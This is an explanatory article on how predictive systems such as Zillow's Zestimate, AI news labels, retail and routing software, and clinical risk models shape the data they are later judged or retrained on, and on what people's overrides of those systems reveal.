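Buyers seem to resist more. Zillow updates the Zestimate after a home is listed, and a 1% higher update raised the sale price by only 0.08% for a given list price. This result comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and excludes Texas because the state doesn't require sellers to disclose their prices. When Fu and colleagues left out the June update, the effect fell to 0.05% and could have been due to chance.

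### Do the errors fade?

Using these estimates, Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes. Each had a baseline price, the price it would fetch if Zestimates didn't exist. In week 21 they added errors to every Zestimate, averaging 20% too high. List prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to the baseline after about 60 simulated weeks.

They give two main reasons. First, each step passes on only part of the error. A 1% error in a Zestimate moves the list price by less than 1%, and later Zestimates and sale prices by less still. Hardt's retraining rule settles for the same reason when the model's weight in the next round is below one. Second, the simulated Zestimate averages many comparable homes, so one odd sale has little effect and errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the homes share, which is why the simulation needed a market-wide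 mistake to produce a visible effect. Fu and colleagues also found that Zillow was more likely to hide a Zestimate that was far from the list price, which could further limit the spread of errors.

The simulation may make the errors fade too fast. In the data, a 1% higher list price went with a 0.94% higher sale price. Fu and colleagues treat this as a correlation, and their simulation includes only the Zestimate's 0.08% effect on the sale price. If higher list prices do raise sale prices that much, a 1% overestimate in the Zestimate would raise the sale price by about 0.75%, and a 20% overestimate would still be about 5% after five rounds of sales. The error would eventually fade, but families who bought in the meantime would have overpaid.

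Fu and colleagues then used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a real disturbance. They looked at homes listed in the four weeks before the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020 and sold afterward. Given their list prices, type and neighborhood, these homes sold for more than expected in some zip codes and for less in others. If the loop amplified such disturbances, the two groups of zip codes should have drifted apart.

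The gap in sale prices between the groups shrank from 4.7% for homes listed in May and June to 2.7% in July and August, and was slightly negative by the end of the year. The Zestimates are less reassuring. For homes about to be listed, they were 4.5% higher in the first group in July and August, 2.1% higher in September and October, and 4.0% higher in November and December. The last two figures could be due to chance, but they are too noisy to show that the gap closed. The test also includes no market without Zestimates, so it can't separate the loop's effect from that of neighbors copying each other's prices, as they ordinarily do.

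### When reliance grows with reported accuracy

The simulation keeps people's reliance on the Zestimate fixed, but Malik and Manzoor let it grow. In their theoretical market, sellers combine their own valuation with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm more weight when its reported error is smaller. The algorithm's owner measures that error against sale prices, which move toward the algorithm's valuations as people rely on it. The reported error therefore shrinks even if the algorithm is no better, so people rely on it more, and the reported error shrinks again.

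A simplified version of the model needs only two rules:

reliance = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (reported error)²)

reported error = (1 − reliance) × error reported before anyone saw the estimate.

Suppose sellers are typically off by $10,000 when they value a home themselves, and the algorithm is off by $15,000.

| Round | Reliance on the algorithm | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $15,000 |
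| 1 | 31% | $10,400 |
| 2 | 48% | $7,800 |
| 3 | 62% | $5,700 |
| 4 | 76% | $3,600 |
| 5 | 88% | $1,800 |

After a few more rounds, sellers rely on the algorithm completely and it appears perfect, but it is still wrong by about $15,000. If its first reported error had been at least twice the sellers' own, the process would have stopped at partial reliance. Sellers are therefore more likely to end up relying completely on an algorithm that starts out fairly good than on a poor one.

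Malik and Manzoor conclude that total reliance on the algorithm can leave sellers worse off than they would be without it, depending on their impatience, their aversion to risk and how well they could have priced the home themselves. In their model, buyers and sellers learn from each other before they agree on a price, which reduces the variance of their errors to a sixth, as if each sale averaged six independent valuations. In the example, sale prices without the algorithm would be off by about $4,100. With total reliance, the effective number of valuations falls from six to one, the algorithm's. Home values keep changing, but private information no longer reaches prices, so prices become erratic.

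Malik and Manzoor's evidence for this mechanism is weaker than their evidence that the loop exists. Using Zillow's algorithm updates, they estimate that adding $10,000 to a Zestimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500, a reliance of 15%. They also find that reliance varies with the width of the range Zillow displays around each Zestimate, so people seem to respond to the reported confidence. As a sign of overconfidence, they point to the three months after a major update in June 2021, when the displayed ranges widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the estimate although the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. One explanation is that the earlier ranges were too narrow, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

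The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Malik and Manzoor agree with Fu and colleagues that a mistake about one home fades, and they expect no price bubble because the mistakes differ from home to home. The papers differ on whether people's own judgment keeps its weight. Fu and colleagues' simulated homes all have a baseline price that always influences sales, so the errors have to fade. Malik and Manzoor's sellers don't realize that the reported error is too low, and the company doesn't correct it, so the weight on private judgment can fall to zero.

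Zillow's figures show that the American market is far from that end state. If everyone relied on Zestimates completely, the reported error would be close to zero. But in July 2025, almost two decades after Zillow began publishing Zestimates, about 17% of homes not yet for sale had Zestimates more than 20% away from the eventual price. The data are still compatible with a weaker form of the problem. At 15% reliance, the formula implies that a true error of about 8.5% would appear as the 7.2% that Zillow reports. Neither paper tracks reliance from year to year, so neither shows whether people are using their own judgment less.

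### An aggregator that learns from the people it advises

Home sales supply new information every week, but rumors, forecasts and opinions often circulate without any, and people then learn mostly from each other. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a group also consults an AI system that trains on the group's own beliefs.

In their model, each person starts with one noisy observation of an unknown quantity and receives no further news. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, a standard model of social learning known as the DeGroot model. They also give some weight to the AI's output, which changes according to

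new output = m × old output + (1 − m) × weighted average of current beliefs.

Here m is the AI's memory. An m of 0.9 means the AI updates slowly, and an m of 0.1 means its output closely follows people's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the learning gap, which is the distance between this consensus and the simple average of all the original observations. That average is the best use of the information the group started with.

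Suppose one town has 200 people, another has 100, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they live in the same town. The larger town's observations should get 67% of the weight in the final consensus. Without an AI they get 78%, because people in the larger town mostly hear from each other, and people in the smaller town also hear a good deal from the larger one.

The example now includes an AI that gives the larger town 67% of the weight in its training data, in line with its population. In one version, people in the larger town give the AI 50% of the weight when they update their beliefs, and people in the smaller town give it 5%. In the other, the figures are reversed. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives the following weights.

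| Larger town's weight in the consensus (ideal: 67%) | No AI | Slow updating (m = 0.9) | Fast updating (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger town relies on the AI | 78% | 64% | 59% |
| Smaller town relies on the AI | 78% | 76% | 83% |

The slow AI improves the consensus in both cases. The fast one makes it worse when the smaller town relies on it, because its output follows current beliefs, which the larger town already dominates. Changing the training data doesn't solve this, because no single mix helps in both cases. With fast updating, the larger town's share of the training data must be between 62% and 89% to help in the first case, and between 13% and 50% in the second. With slow updating, any share between 57% and 70% helps in both.

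Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version for strongly segregated groups. They ask whether any training weights improve learning across a range of segregation levels and patterns of reliance, since a developer can't know these exactly. A range of such weights exists when m is above a threshold, but there are essentially none below it, because a fast AI trains on beliefs it has just changed. Any imbalance in who listens to the AI then feeds back into its training before the group's own conversations can dilute that imbalance.

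The earlier result, that frequent retraining helps a model recover from a bad start, depends on a supply of new information, which is missing here. Hardt's video platform gets new information from viewers in every round, so it learns more by retraining more often. Acemoglu and colleagues' towns get no news after the first day, so speed only affects whose old information counts. Most companies are somewhere in between. A florist hears about new events every week, but a chain that updates its forecast every hour will mostly be learning from orders that its previous forecast shaped.

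Adjusting the training data for fairness is difficult for the same reason. If the two towns rely equally on the AI and the larger one gets more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus worse. Favoring the smaller town can help, but only if the towns are moderately segregated. If they mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects. If they barely talk, nothing offsets the AI's tilt toward the smaller town.

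### Why local aggregators do better

In a second version, each town has firsthand knowledge of a different topic. The larger town might know about its hospital and the smaller one about its factory. Two local aggregators, one for each topic, replace the global one. Each trains only on the beliefs of the town that knows its topic, and that town relies on it more than the other town does.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that learning on both towns' topics is better with the two local aggregators than with none, and that replacing the two with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator has to use the same training weights for both topics. If it gives most of the weight to the larger town, it is good on the hospital and poor on the factory. Shifting weight to the smaller town improves it on the factory but makes it worse on the hospital.

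Much of the benefit of a local aggregator comes from how the model treats ignorance. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others listen to them as much as to anybody else. In the example, only people in the smaller town know anything about the factory, yet without an aggregator their knowledge ends up with just 22% of the weight. A local aggregator helps by leaving out the people who know nothing. Real people can often say that they don't know, which would reduce the need for one.

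The result against global aggregation also applies only to systems that weigh the two groups identically on every topic. A central model could learn to give more weight to the smaller town's judgments about its factory, just as a Zestimate can use recent sales near a home. The theorem is therefore an argument against ignoring which group knows more about a topic, and a company can take that into account without running a separate model in every town.

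### When everyone sees the same AI signal

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people change their minds gradually and repeatedly. Online, a person often reacts once, after seeing what earlier people did. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for AI labels that mark news stories as probably real or fake.

Lu and colleagues start from the classic theory of information cascades. People judge a story one after another. Each has a private impression that is right with probability q, and each can see the earlier judgments but not the impressions behind them. Once the earlier judgments outweigh any single impression, everybody copies them, and later judgments contain no new information. Lu and colleagues then add an AI label that every user sees. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first user follows it regardless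 of her own impression. The second user learns nothing from her judgment, so he also follows the AI, and so does everyone after him.

Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and users have an AI that is right 85% of the time. Then 1,000 users will all agree with the AI's label, so the crowd will be right exactly as often as the AI. Their 1,000 judgments are worth only about two independent impressions, though a reader might take them as overwhelming evidence.

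A more accurate AI can therefore make a crowd's combined judgment less accurate. The first row below describes an AI slightly less accurate than its users. They treat its label as weak evidence, so some of their own impressions get into the record.

| AI's accuracy | What users do | How often the crowd ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | Combine it with their own impressions | 80% |
| 71% | All copy it | 71% |
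| 85% | All copy it | 85% |

In the first row, the crowd is right 89% of the time when the AI is right, and it corrects 62% of the AI's mistakes. In the other rows, it corrects none. Copying the AI beats treating it as weak evidence only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. The threshold is higher if spreading a falsehood is worse than missing a truth.

Lu and colleagues compared the theory with data from an earlier experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Perfectly rational users would all have copied the AI, but not all of these people did. When people formed an impression before seeing the AI's label, they gave the label about half as much weight as their own impression. A minority gave it more weight than their own view,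 which is enough to start a cascade if such people go first.

This caution kept private impressions in the record, but they were too poor for this to help much. The crowd also remained vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the consensus was right well under half the time in both groups that saw the label, compared with about 54% in the group that didn't.

People also gave a label more weight when they saw it before forming their own impression. It then counted for as much as about six earlier users' judgments, compared with about 3.5 when they saw it afterward. A florist's ordering screen usually shows the recommended number before the manager has thought about her own.

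## What people add when they override the system

The florist whose screen recommends 43 bouquets can still override it by typing 70. Overrides let the chain test step 1 of the argument, that the records hold information the model can't get elsewhere. If overrides never improve on the recommendations, the chain loses nothing by replacing its managers' judgment.

An override doesn't prove that a manager knows something the system doesn't, though. She might order 70 because a customer mentioned the graduation, because she always orders extra in June, because an empty shelf embarrasses her more than a full bin, or because her bonus depends on sales and head office pays for the waste. The database shows an order of 70 in all four cases.

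### How to tell knowledge from habit

A chain can test whether overrides help by ignoring some of them at random. Suppose 20 managers each hear a rumor of an event and raise their orders from the system's 43 to 70. Half the rumors are true, and those managers get 70 customers each, while the rest get 40. Head office lets ten of the 20 orders stand, chosen at random, and resets the other ten to 43.

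| Average weekly profit per shop | Rumor is true | Rumor is false | All 20 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 70 stands | $420 | $120 | $270 |
| Head office resets it to 43 | $258 | $228 | $243 |

Each override is worth $27 on average, even though half the managers were wrong. At these prices, overriding is profitable if more than 40% of the rumors are true.

Without the random choice, head office would probably compare the managers who overrode with those who accepted 43. If the other 80 shops had no events, they earned $228 each, so overriding would seem to add $42. Part of that difference comes from the events, which make a shop busier whatever its manager orders. Such a comparison can also understate the value of overriding, because people often override in difficult cases, which turn out badly whoever decides.

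Random assignment shows whether overrides help but not why, so researchers look at what prompts them. A manager who adds four bouquets every week isn't responding to news, and anyone can predict her next override from the last ten. If a predictable override helps, a model can copy it, and the chain no longer needs her to make it. Only she can supply the overrides that nobody could have predicted from the records and that still turn out to be right.

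*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines whether college advisers who use an algorithm draw on information it lacks, without assuming that they choose rationally. It cites an earlier finding that people often blend their own judgment with an algorithm's and rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable. For example, a florist who is sure that 70 customers will come may order for only 55 if the algorithm's forecast is lower. Her override then understates what she knows, and so will a study that measures the value of that override.

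### Old products and new ones

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from each store, using local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The retailer's buyers, who work for the company rather than individual stores, rejected more than half of these suggestions. For 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the retailer ignored overrides at random, following the buyers in some stores and the software in others.

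The stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for parts new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall figure was negative because the vast majority of parts were in the mature or declining stages.

The buyers got information that wasn't in the company's database by talking regularly to the manufacturers that supply dealerships. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer has few sales to learn from. The manufacturers already know what is selling. For old parts, the retailer's own sales history was a better guide than those conversations.

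This suggests that the retailer would do better to follow the buyers on new parts and the software on everything else than to follow either one throughout. If new parts brought in 5% of its profit, it would gain a little over 1% compared with following the software everywhere, and it would avoid the buyers' losses on everything else.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, describes a similar split. Managers improved on forecasts when historical data was scarce or conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from other people in the business or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

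Both results connect step 1 with step 4 (the world changes and the model needs fresh information). People add the most when something is new, so a study done in a calm year will find that they add little. A company that removes its managers' discretion because of such a study may not notice a loss until the next new product or school.

The most recent field evidence comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts a list of cases chosen by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts whose lists came from the algorithm, which suggests that the managers knew something about matching cases to people that the algorithm missed.

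Separately, Ferreira and Cermeño León added a suggested completion date to some cases at random, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. The agency therefore did better when managers kept the decision and analysts got a suggested date. But an analyst can meet a deadline and still make a poor decision.

### Costs that the system left out

People also override a system because it pursues the wrong goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) compares a supermarket chain's automated advice on what to reorder and when with the orders its managers actually placed. The data cover 19,417 combinations of product and store, across five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

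The managers' overrides made sense, although they look like a habit and the researchers could predict them from factors such as case size relative to the product's average sales and the available shelf space. The software ignored the work of unpacking deliveries, which the managers spread over the week. They also seem to have gained some sales by keeping shelves fuller.

Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the software's recommendations accordingly. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. In this case the managers' judgment was valuable mainly as something to copy once, but it could be copied only because they had been overriding the software. If the chain had made them accept every order, its records would have shown deliveries arriving on busy days but no sign that the managers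 objected.

Store managers don't always have a good reason to change the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which managers regularly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. The researchers expected behavioral biases to cause these departures.

Workers may also depart from a plan because it is awkward to carry out. In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells each packer which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. They distinguish "information deviations," where the worker has a better solution than the algorithm, from "complexity deviations," where the worker can't follow a precise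 plan or doesn't want to. For example, the items may not fit in the real box as planned, or a packer at the end of a shift may not have the patience to follow the plan. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box and to change the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. For the packages that the new version singled out, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

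The redesign learned from overrides what packers would do, which is different from learning what they knew. If a packer takes a bigger box because the small one is fiddly, prescribing the bigger box from the start saves her time, even though nobody has discovered a better way to pack the order. Copying overrides can therefore make a system run more smoothly without adding any information about the world, and it will reproduce bad habits as readily as good ones.

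### Old habits at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, sells off its remaining stock at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the clearance prices. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommends prices to maximize revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. The company then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision on prices to the managers.

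Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how Zara's managers responded to the software's price recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owns the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise runs them. When managers disagreed with the software, they usually wanted a lower price. Half of its recommendations were to leave the price alone, whereas the median manager's decision was a cut of about 20%.

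To find out whether the overrides reflected local knowledge, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared them with how managers had set prices before. Under the old rule of thumb, a manager cut the price of a group of products when its stock would otherwise outlast the sale. Managers also let prices converge so that they had fewer to set each week.

The overrides followed the same rule. For each extra week a group of products would take to sell out, the chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points, and the price changes were larger too. Managers who overrode also ended up with fewer distinct prices than the software recommended. Overrides based on local news would have no particular reason to follow the old rule of thumb.

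Clearing the stock can cost a shop money. If 60 of 100 coats would sell at €50 and all 100 at €25, the lower price clears the stock but brings in €2,500 instead of €3,000. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so self-interest doesn't explain their preference for clearing stock. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute it to both attachment to the old method and weekly reports that made stock more noticeable than revenue.

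The evidence that overrides hurt at Zara is less direct than in the car-parts experiment, because Zara never ignored overrides at random. It comes from the 2008 pilot and from the next three years, when revenue improved as managers accepted more recommendations, though other things may also have changed. Some of the overrides may have been good, but hidden among many that followed the old rule.

Averages can hide skilled people as well as good decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they picked out relevant signals in information the algorithm didn't have. With so few judges, luck may explain part of this. The review also cites Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a convicted person's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed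 from algorithmic advice on sentencing. Black people received longer sentences, which suggests that prejudice drove some of the overrides. Removing judges' discretion would remove both the skill and the prejudice, so a court considering it would need to know which judges' overrides reflect skill and which reflect prejudice.

### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers depart from their plans more often than anyone else in these studies. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) cites an MIT student project by Li and Phillips, which found that 75% of deliveries at a soft-drink company did not follow the planned order. Li and Phillips could also predict drivers' decisions to deviate with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. If drivers in both countries deviated 75% of the time, always guessing "deviate" would have been right 75%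 of the time, so the Mexican figure is weak evidence that the company's records already contained most of what the drivers knew.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied 1.4 million deliveries over six months in Shanghai. They used predicted travel times to calculate the fastest route through a courier's remaining stops, then checked whether the courier went to the first stop on that route. Couriers did so 47% of the time. The share was 65% when two packages remained, when choosing at random would give 50%, and below 30% when 14 or more remained.

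Couriers seemed to prefer immediate savings, going to a nearby address even when a longer trip first would have shortened the whole route. They tended to skip the fastest route's next stop if it was more than about 37% farther away than an alternative. Half of the actual routes had predicted travel times at least 54% longer than the fastest route. Actual travel times also exceeded the predictions, so Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the couriers didn't have better information about traffic than the model did. The losses were greater for inexperienced couriers, so some of what couriers learn on the job is useful.

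These figures may exaggerate the couriers' mistakes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul didn't know what advice the couriers saw, so they calculated the "recommendation" themselves, and the couriers may never have rejected it. Their measure also counts only travel time. A courier who waits until people are home may drive farther but avoid a second trip, which 10% to 15% of packages need.

The third reason is that the travel-time model was trained on trips that couriers chose to make, but the researchers used it to estimate trips that couriers avoided. If couriers avoid a street because trucks block it every morning, the data contain few slow mornings there. The model will predict that the street is fast, and the "fastest" route will use it.

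Suppose a navigation app estimates the speed of each street from its users' phones, and roadworks lead it to send everyone another way. When the roadworks end, traffic on the street speeds up, but the app has no data showing this until some drivers ignore its directions and take their usual street. If everyone followed the directions, the app could keep avoiding a clear street until it sent somebody to check.

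### What the Amazon challenge measured

Amazon has tried to learn directly from how its drivers depart from planned routes. In 2021, it ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge with MIT and released 6,112 real delivery routes from 17 American depots, averaging 148 stops each. Contestants had to write software that predicts the order in which an experienced driver would visit the stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that the organizers hoped understanding these departures would lead to safer and more efficient routes.

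This reverses the usual aim of route planning, which is to find the fastest route. Cook, Held and Helsgaun, who won the $100,000 top prize, compared drivers' routes with the fastest possible ones in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). They used 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated highly and on which drivers delivered every package at the first attempt. The fastest routes took about three hours of driving on average, and the drivers' routes took 23 minutes (12.9%) longer. Time slots promised to customers don't seem to explain the difference, because the drivers missed 647 of them, about as many as software that ignored the slots.

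The contest score measures how much a predicted route differs from the driver's, and a perfect match scores zero.

| Predicted route | Score |
|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with rules for the order of the zones | 0.020 |
| The same, if the software is told the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

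Most of the improvement comes from zones, the small areas of about seven stops that Amazon divides a route into. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, which accounts for about six of the 23 extra minutes. They also tended to visit zones in the order of their codes, going from A-2.1D to A-2.2D to A-2.3D and then back from A-2.3C to A-2.1C. Cook and colleagues taught their software to follow these codes and to copy the order of zones from a similar earlier route.

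A driver who knows where to park and which streets are jammed at school time would have little reason to visit a neighborhood's zones in the order of their codes. Amazon's route planner more likely chose that order. Drivers receive a computed route and adjust it as they go, and the data record only the result. Cook and colleagues think the overall shape of the routes probably comes from Amazon's algorithms and the small adjustments from the drivers. Because Amazon didn't release the planned routes, nobody outside the company can separate the two.

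If every driver had obeyed the planner, the 6,112 routes would have been the planner's own. Contestants could have scored just as well, or better, because an algorithm's output is easier to predict than a person's. But they would have learned about Amazon's planner and nothing about parking, and a company that trained a new planner on their predictions would have reproduced its old one. Their scores would not have revealed this, because a perfect copy of the planner would score the same as a perfect understanding of drivers.

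Amazon also rated each route as high, medium or low quality, using criteria it didn't disclose. If the ratings depend on results, such as late or failed deliveries, they would still contain some information from outside the planner even if every driver followed its routes. But they would only describe routes the planner had chosen.

Researchers are still using these routes. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026) extracts rules about zones from them and predicts new routes better than models that learn only the cost of traveling between pairs of places. The rules may well be useful for planning, but the data can't show whether they describe expert drivers or an older version of Amazon's software. Amazon could settle this by publishing each planned route next to the one the driver took.

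### Reading a falling override rate

Companies often treat a falling override rate as good news because it may mean the model has improved, but it could also mean people have stopped checking its output.

At Zara, managers came to accept more recommendations without any major change to the algorithm. In 2011 the company began showing managers the revenue from their clearance prices, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure for comparison, and acceptance by franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the countries where Zara owns the stores. Acceptance rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations and fell by about 5 among those who had accepted the most. Part of that convergence may be chance, since people with unusually high or low figures in one year tend to be closer to the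 average in the next.

The Alibaba redesign reduced overrides by anticipating them. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe an experiment by Kawaguchi in which workers who stocked vending machines had often ignored an algorithm's recommendations without hurting performance. The workers followed the recommendations more often once the algorithm took their beliefs into account. Override rates can also fall because superiors discourage overrides, as when Amazon's retail managers had to start justifying each one.

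Workload also affects how often managers override, but not always in the same direction. Franchise managers at Zara were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to override for each additional price they had to set within a group of products. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers let the software handle problems that were too complicated for them to work through. If so, they agreed with it most often on the prices they had examined least. Managers in Zara's own-store countries, by contrast, overrode more when they had more prices to set.

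Like the flower shops' records, Zara's can't show whether managers who accepted a recommended price had already planned to choose it or changed their minds after seeing it, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out.

The share of the model's mistakes that people catch is more informative than the override rate. Suppose ten of the 100 flower shops have an event each week. At first the model foresees none of them, and managers correct the order in eight of the ten shops, so the override rate is 8%. Two years later the rate is 2%. Head office may have added school calendars to the model, so that it now foresees eight events and managers catch the other two. Or the model may still foresee none, and managers catch two and miss eight.

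The override rate is the same in both cases, but the chain turns away no customers in the first and 240 a week in the second if each of the eight shops orders 40. Its sales records won't show the difference because they leave out the customers it turned away.

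## Medical predictions that change the outcomes they are judged by

A flower shop's till doesn't record the customers who left empty-handed, so a forecast that is too low may go unnoticed. Hospitals record shock, readmission within 30 days and death whether or not anybody followed a model's advice. If accuracy falls once people act on a model (step 6 of the argument), medicine should be a good place to see it. But hospitals record what happened after doctors had read the prediction and tried to prevent the outcome it predicted.

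### A sepsis warning that works

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to septic shock, in which blood pressure collapses. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock under usual care. Doctors respond to the alerts by giving antibiotics and fluids early, which prevents half of the 40 cases, so 20 patients go into shock.

In the database, the 20 patients whom the warning saved look like the 60 who were never in danger. An auditor sees that the model forecast a 40% risk but only 20% of the flagged patients went into shock. The share of alerts that seem false has risen from 60% to 80%, although the model is as good as it was. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They added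 that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response.

The hospital can harm patients by retraining the model on these records. The retrained model forecasts a 20% risk for patients with the same symptoms. If doctors give early treatment only when the forecast is above 30%, they stop treating these patients early, and 40 patients go into shock.

| Model | Forecast risk | Patients who get early treatment | Patients who go into shock |
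|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | 100 | 20 |

Each forecast is accurate for the previous group of patients but wrong for the next. Doctors who respond more gradually would have a milder problem that is harder to notice. If they treat all these patients when the forecast is 40%, half when it is 20%, and proportionate shares in between, successive forecasts are 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, eventually settling at about 27%. The forecast then matches the record, and an audit finds nothing wrong. But about 27 in every 100 patients go into shock, compared with 20 when doctors used the first model, whose forecasts looked twice as high as they should have been.

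Whether accuracy fell therefore depends on what the predictions are compared with. The first model became less accurate at predicting the outcomes in the database as soon as doctors began to use it. But it was predicting what would have happened under usual care, and it stayed accurate at that until the hospital retrained it. Patients also did better with the model than they would have without it.

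### Other reasons why a forecast looks too high

A model can also overestimate risk because the world has become safer. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of heart surgery, quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved. Its successor came out about 13 years after the original. In such a case the hospital should update the model, because the patients really are at lower risk than predicted.

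A third possibility is that the model never worked well in that hospital. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) cites a model from the records company Epic that performed poorly in independent testing after many American hospitals had adopted it. If doctors at the test site were already acting on its alerts, some of its apparent errors may have been correct warnings about patients the doctors then saved.

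These explanations call for different responses, and a chart of forecasts against outcomes can't distinguish them. A hospital that mistakes a successful warning for a poor one may switch it off. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a viewpoint article, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) worry that misleading accuracy figures will make clinicians lose trust in a useful model. They suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians nearly always do, a drop in measured accuracy could be a sign of success.

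### What retraining did in simulations

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from a simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and simulated what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, then trained models on the altered records.

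They set each model to a sensitivity of 90%, so it flagged 90% of the patients who had the bad outcome. They then compared specificity, the share of the other patients whom the model did not flag. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a model with a specificity of 80% raises 180 false alarms. A 9% loss would increase that to about 245, and a 39% loss to about 460.

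Retraining lowers specificity because treatment reduces the differences that the model relies on. Suppose one group of patients has a 40% risk of dying and a group with milder symptoms has a 20% risk. If doctors treat only the first group and halve its risk, both groups die at the same rate. A model trained on those records can no longer tell the groups apart, so it has to flag both to catch most of the patients at risk.

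Using one model can make a new model less accurate. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning for acute kidney injury, then trained a model on the resulting records to predict death, and that model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Kidney injury can lead to death, so doctors who prevent the injury also prevent some deaths, which weakens the link between early symptoms and death in the data. This bears on step 5 of the argument, that no other source can replace the lost information, because records from a ward that doesn't use a particular model may still reflect another one.

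When two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

The ranges are wide because so much depends on the doctors. If they ignored the alerts, or if the treatment didn't work, the records would hardly change. Vaid and colleagues say that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will act on the alerts or how well the treatment will work. They tested only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, and found no way of updating them that worked in every case.

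In a more recent simulation, reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) left a published model unchanged and altered only the records. They marked some of the flagged patients as treated, then marked some of the treated patients' bad outcomes as prevented. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, though its real ability to identify patients at risk stayed the same.

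### What hospitals have measured

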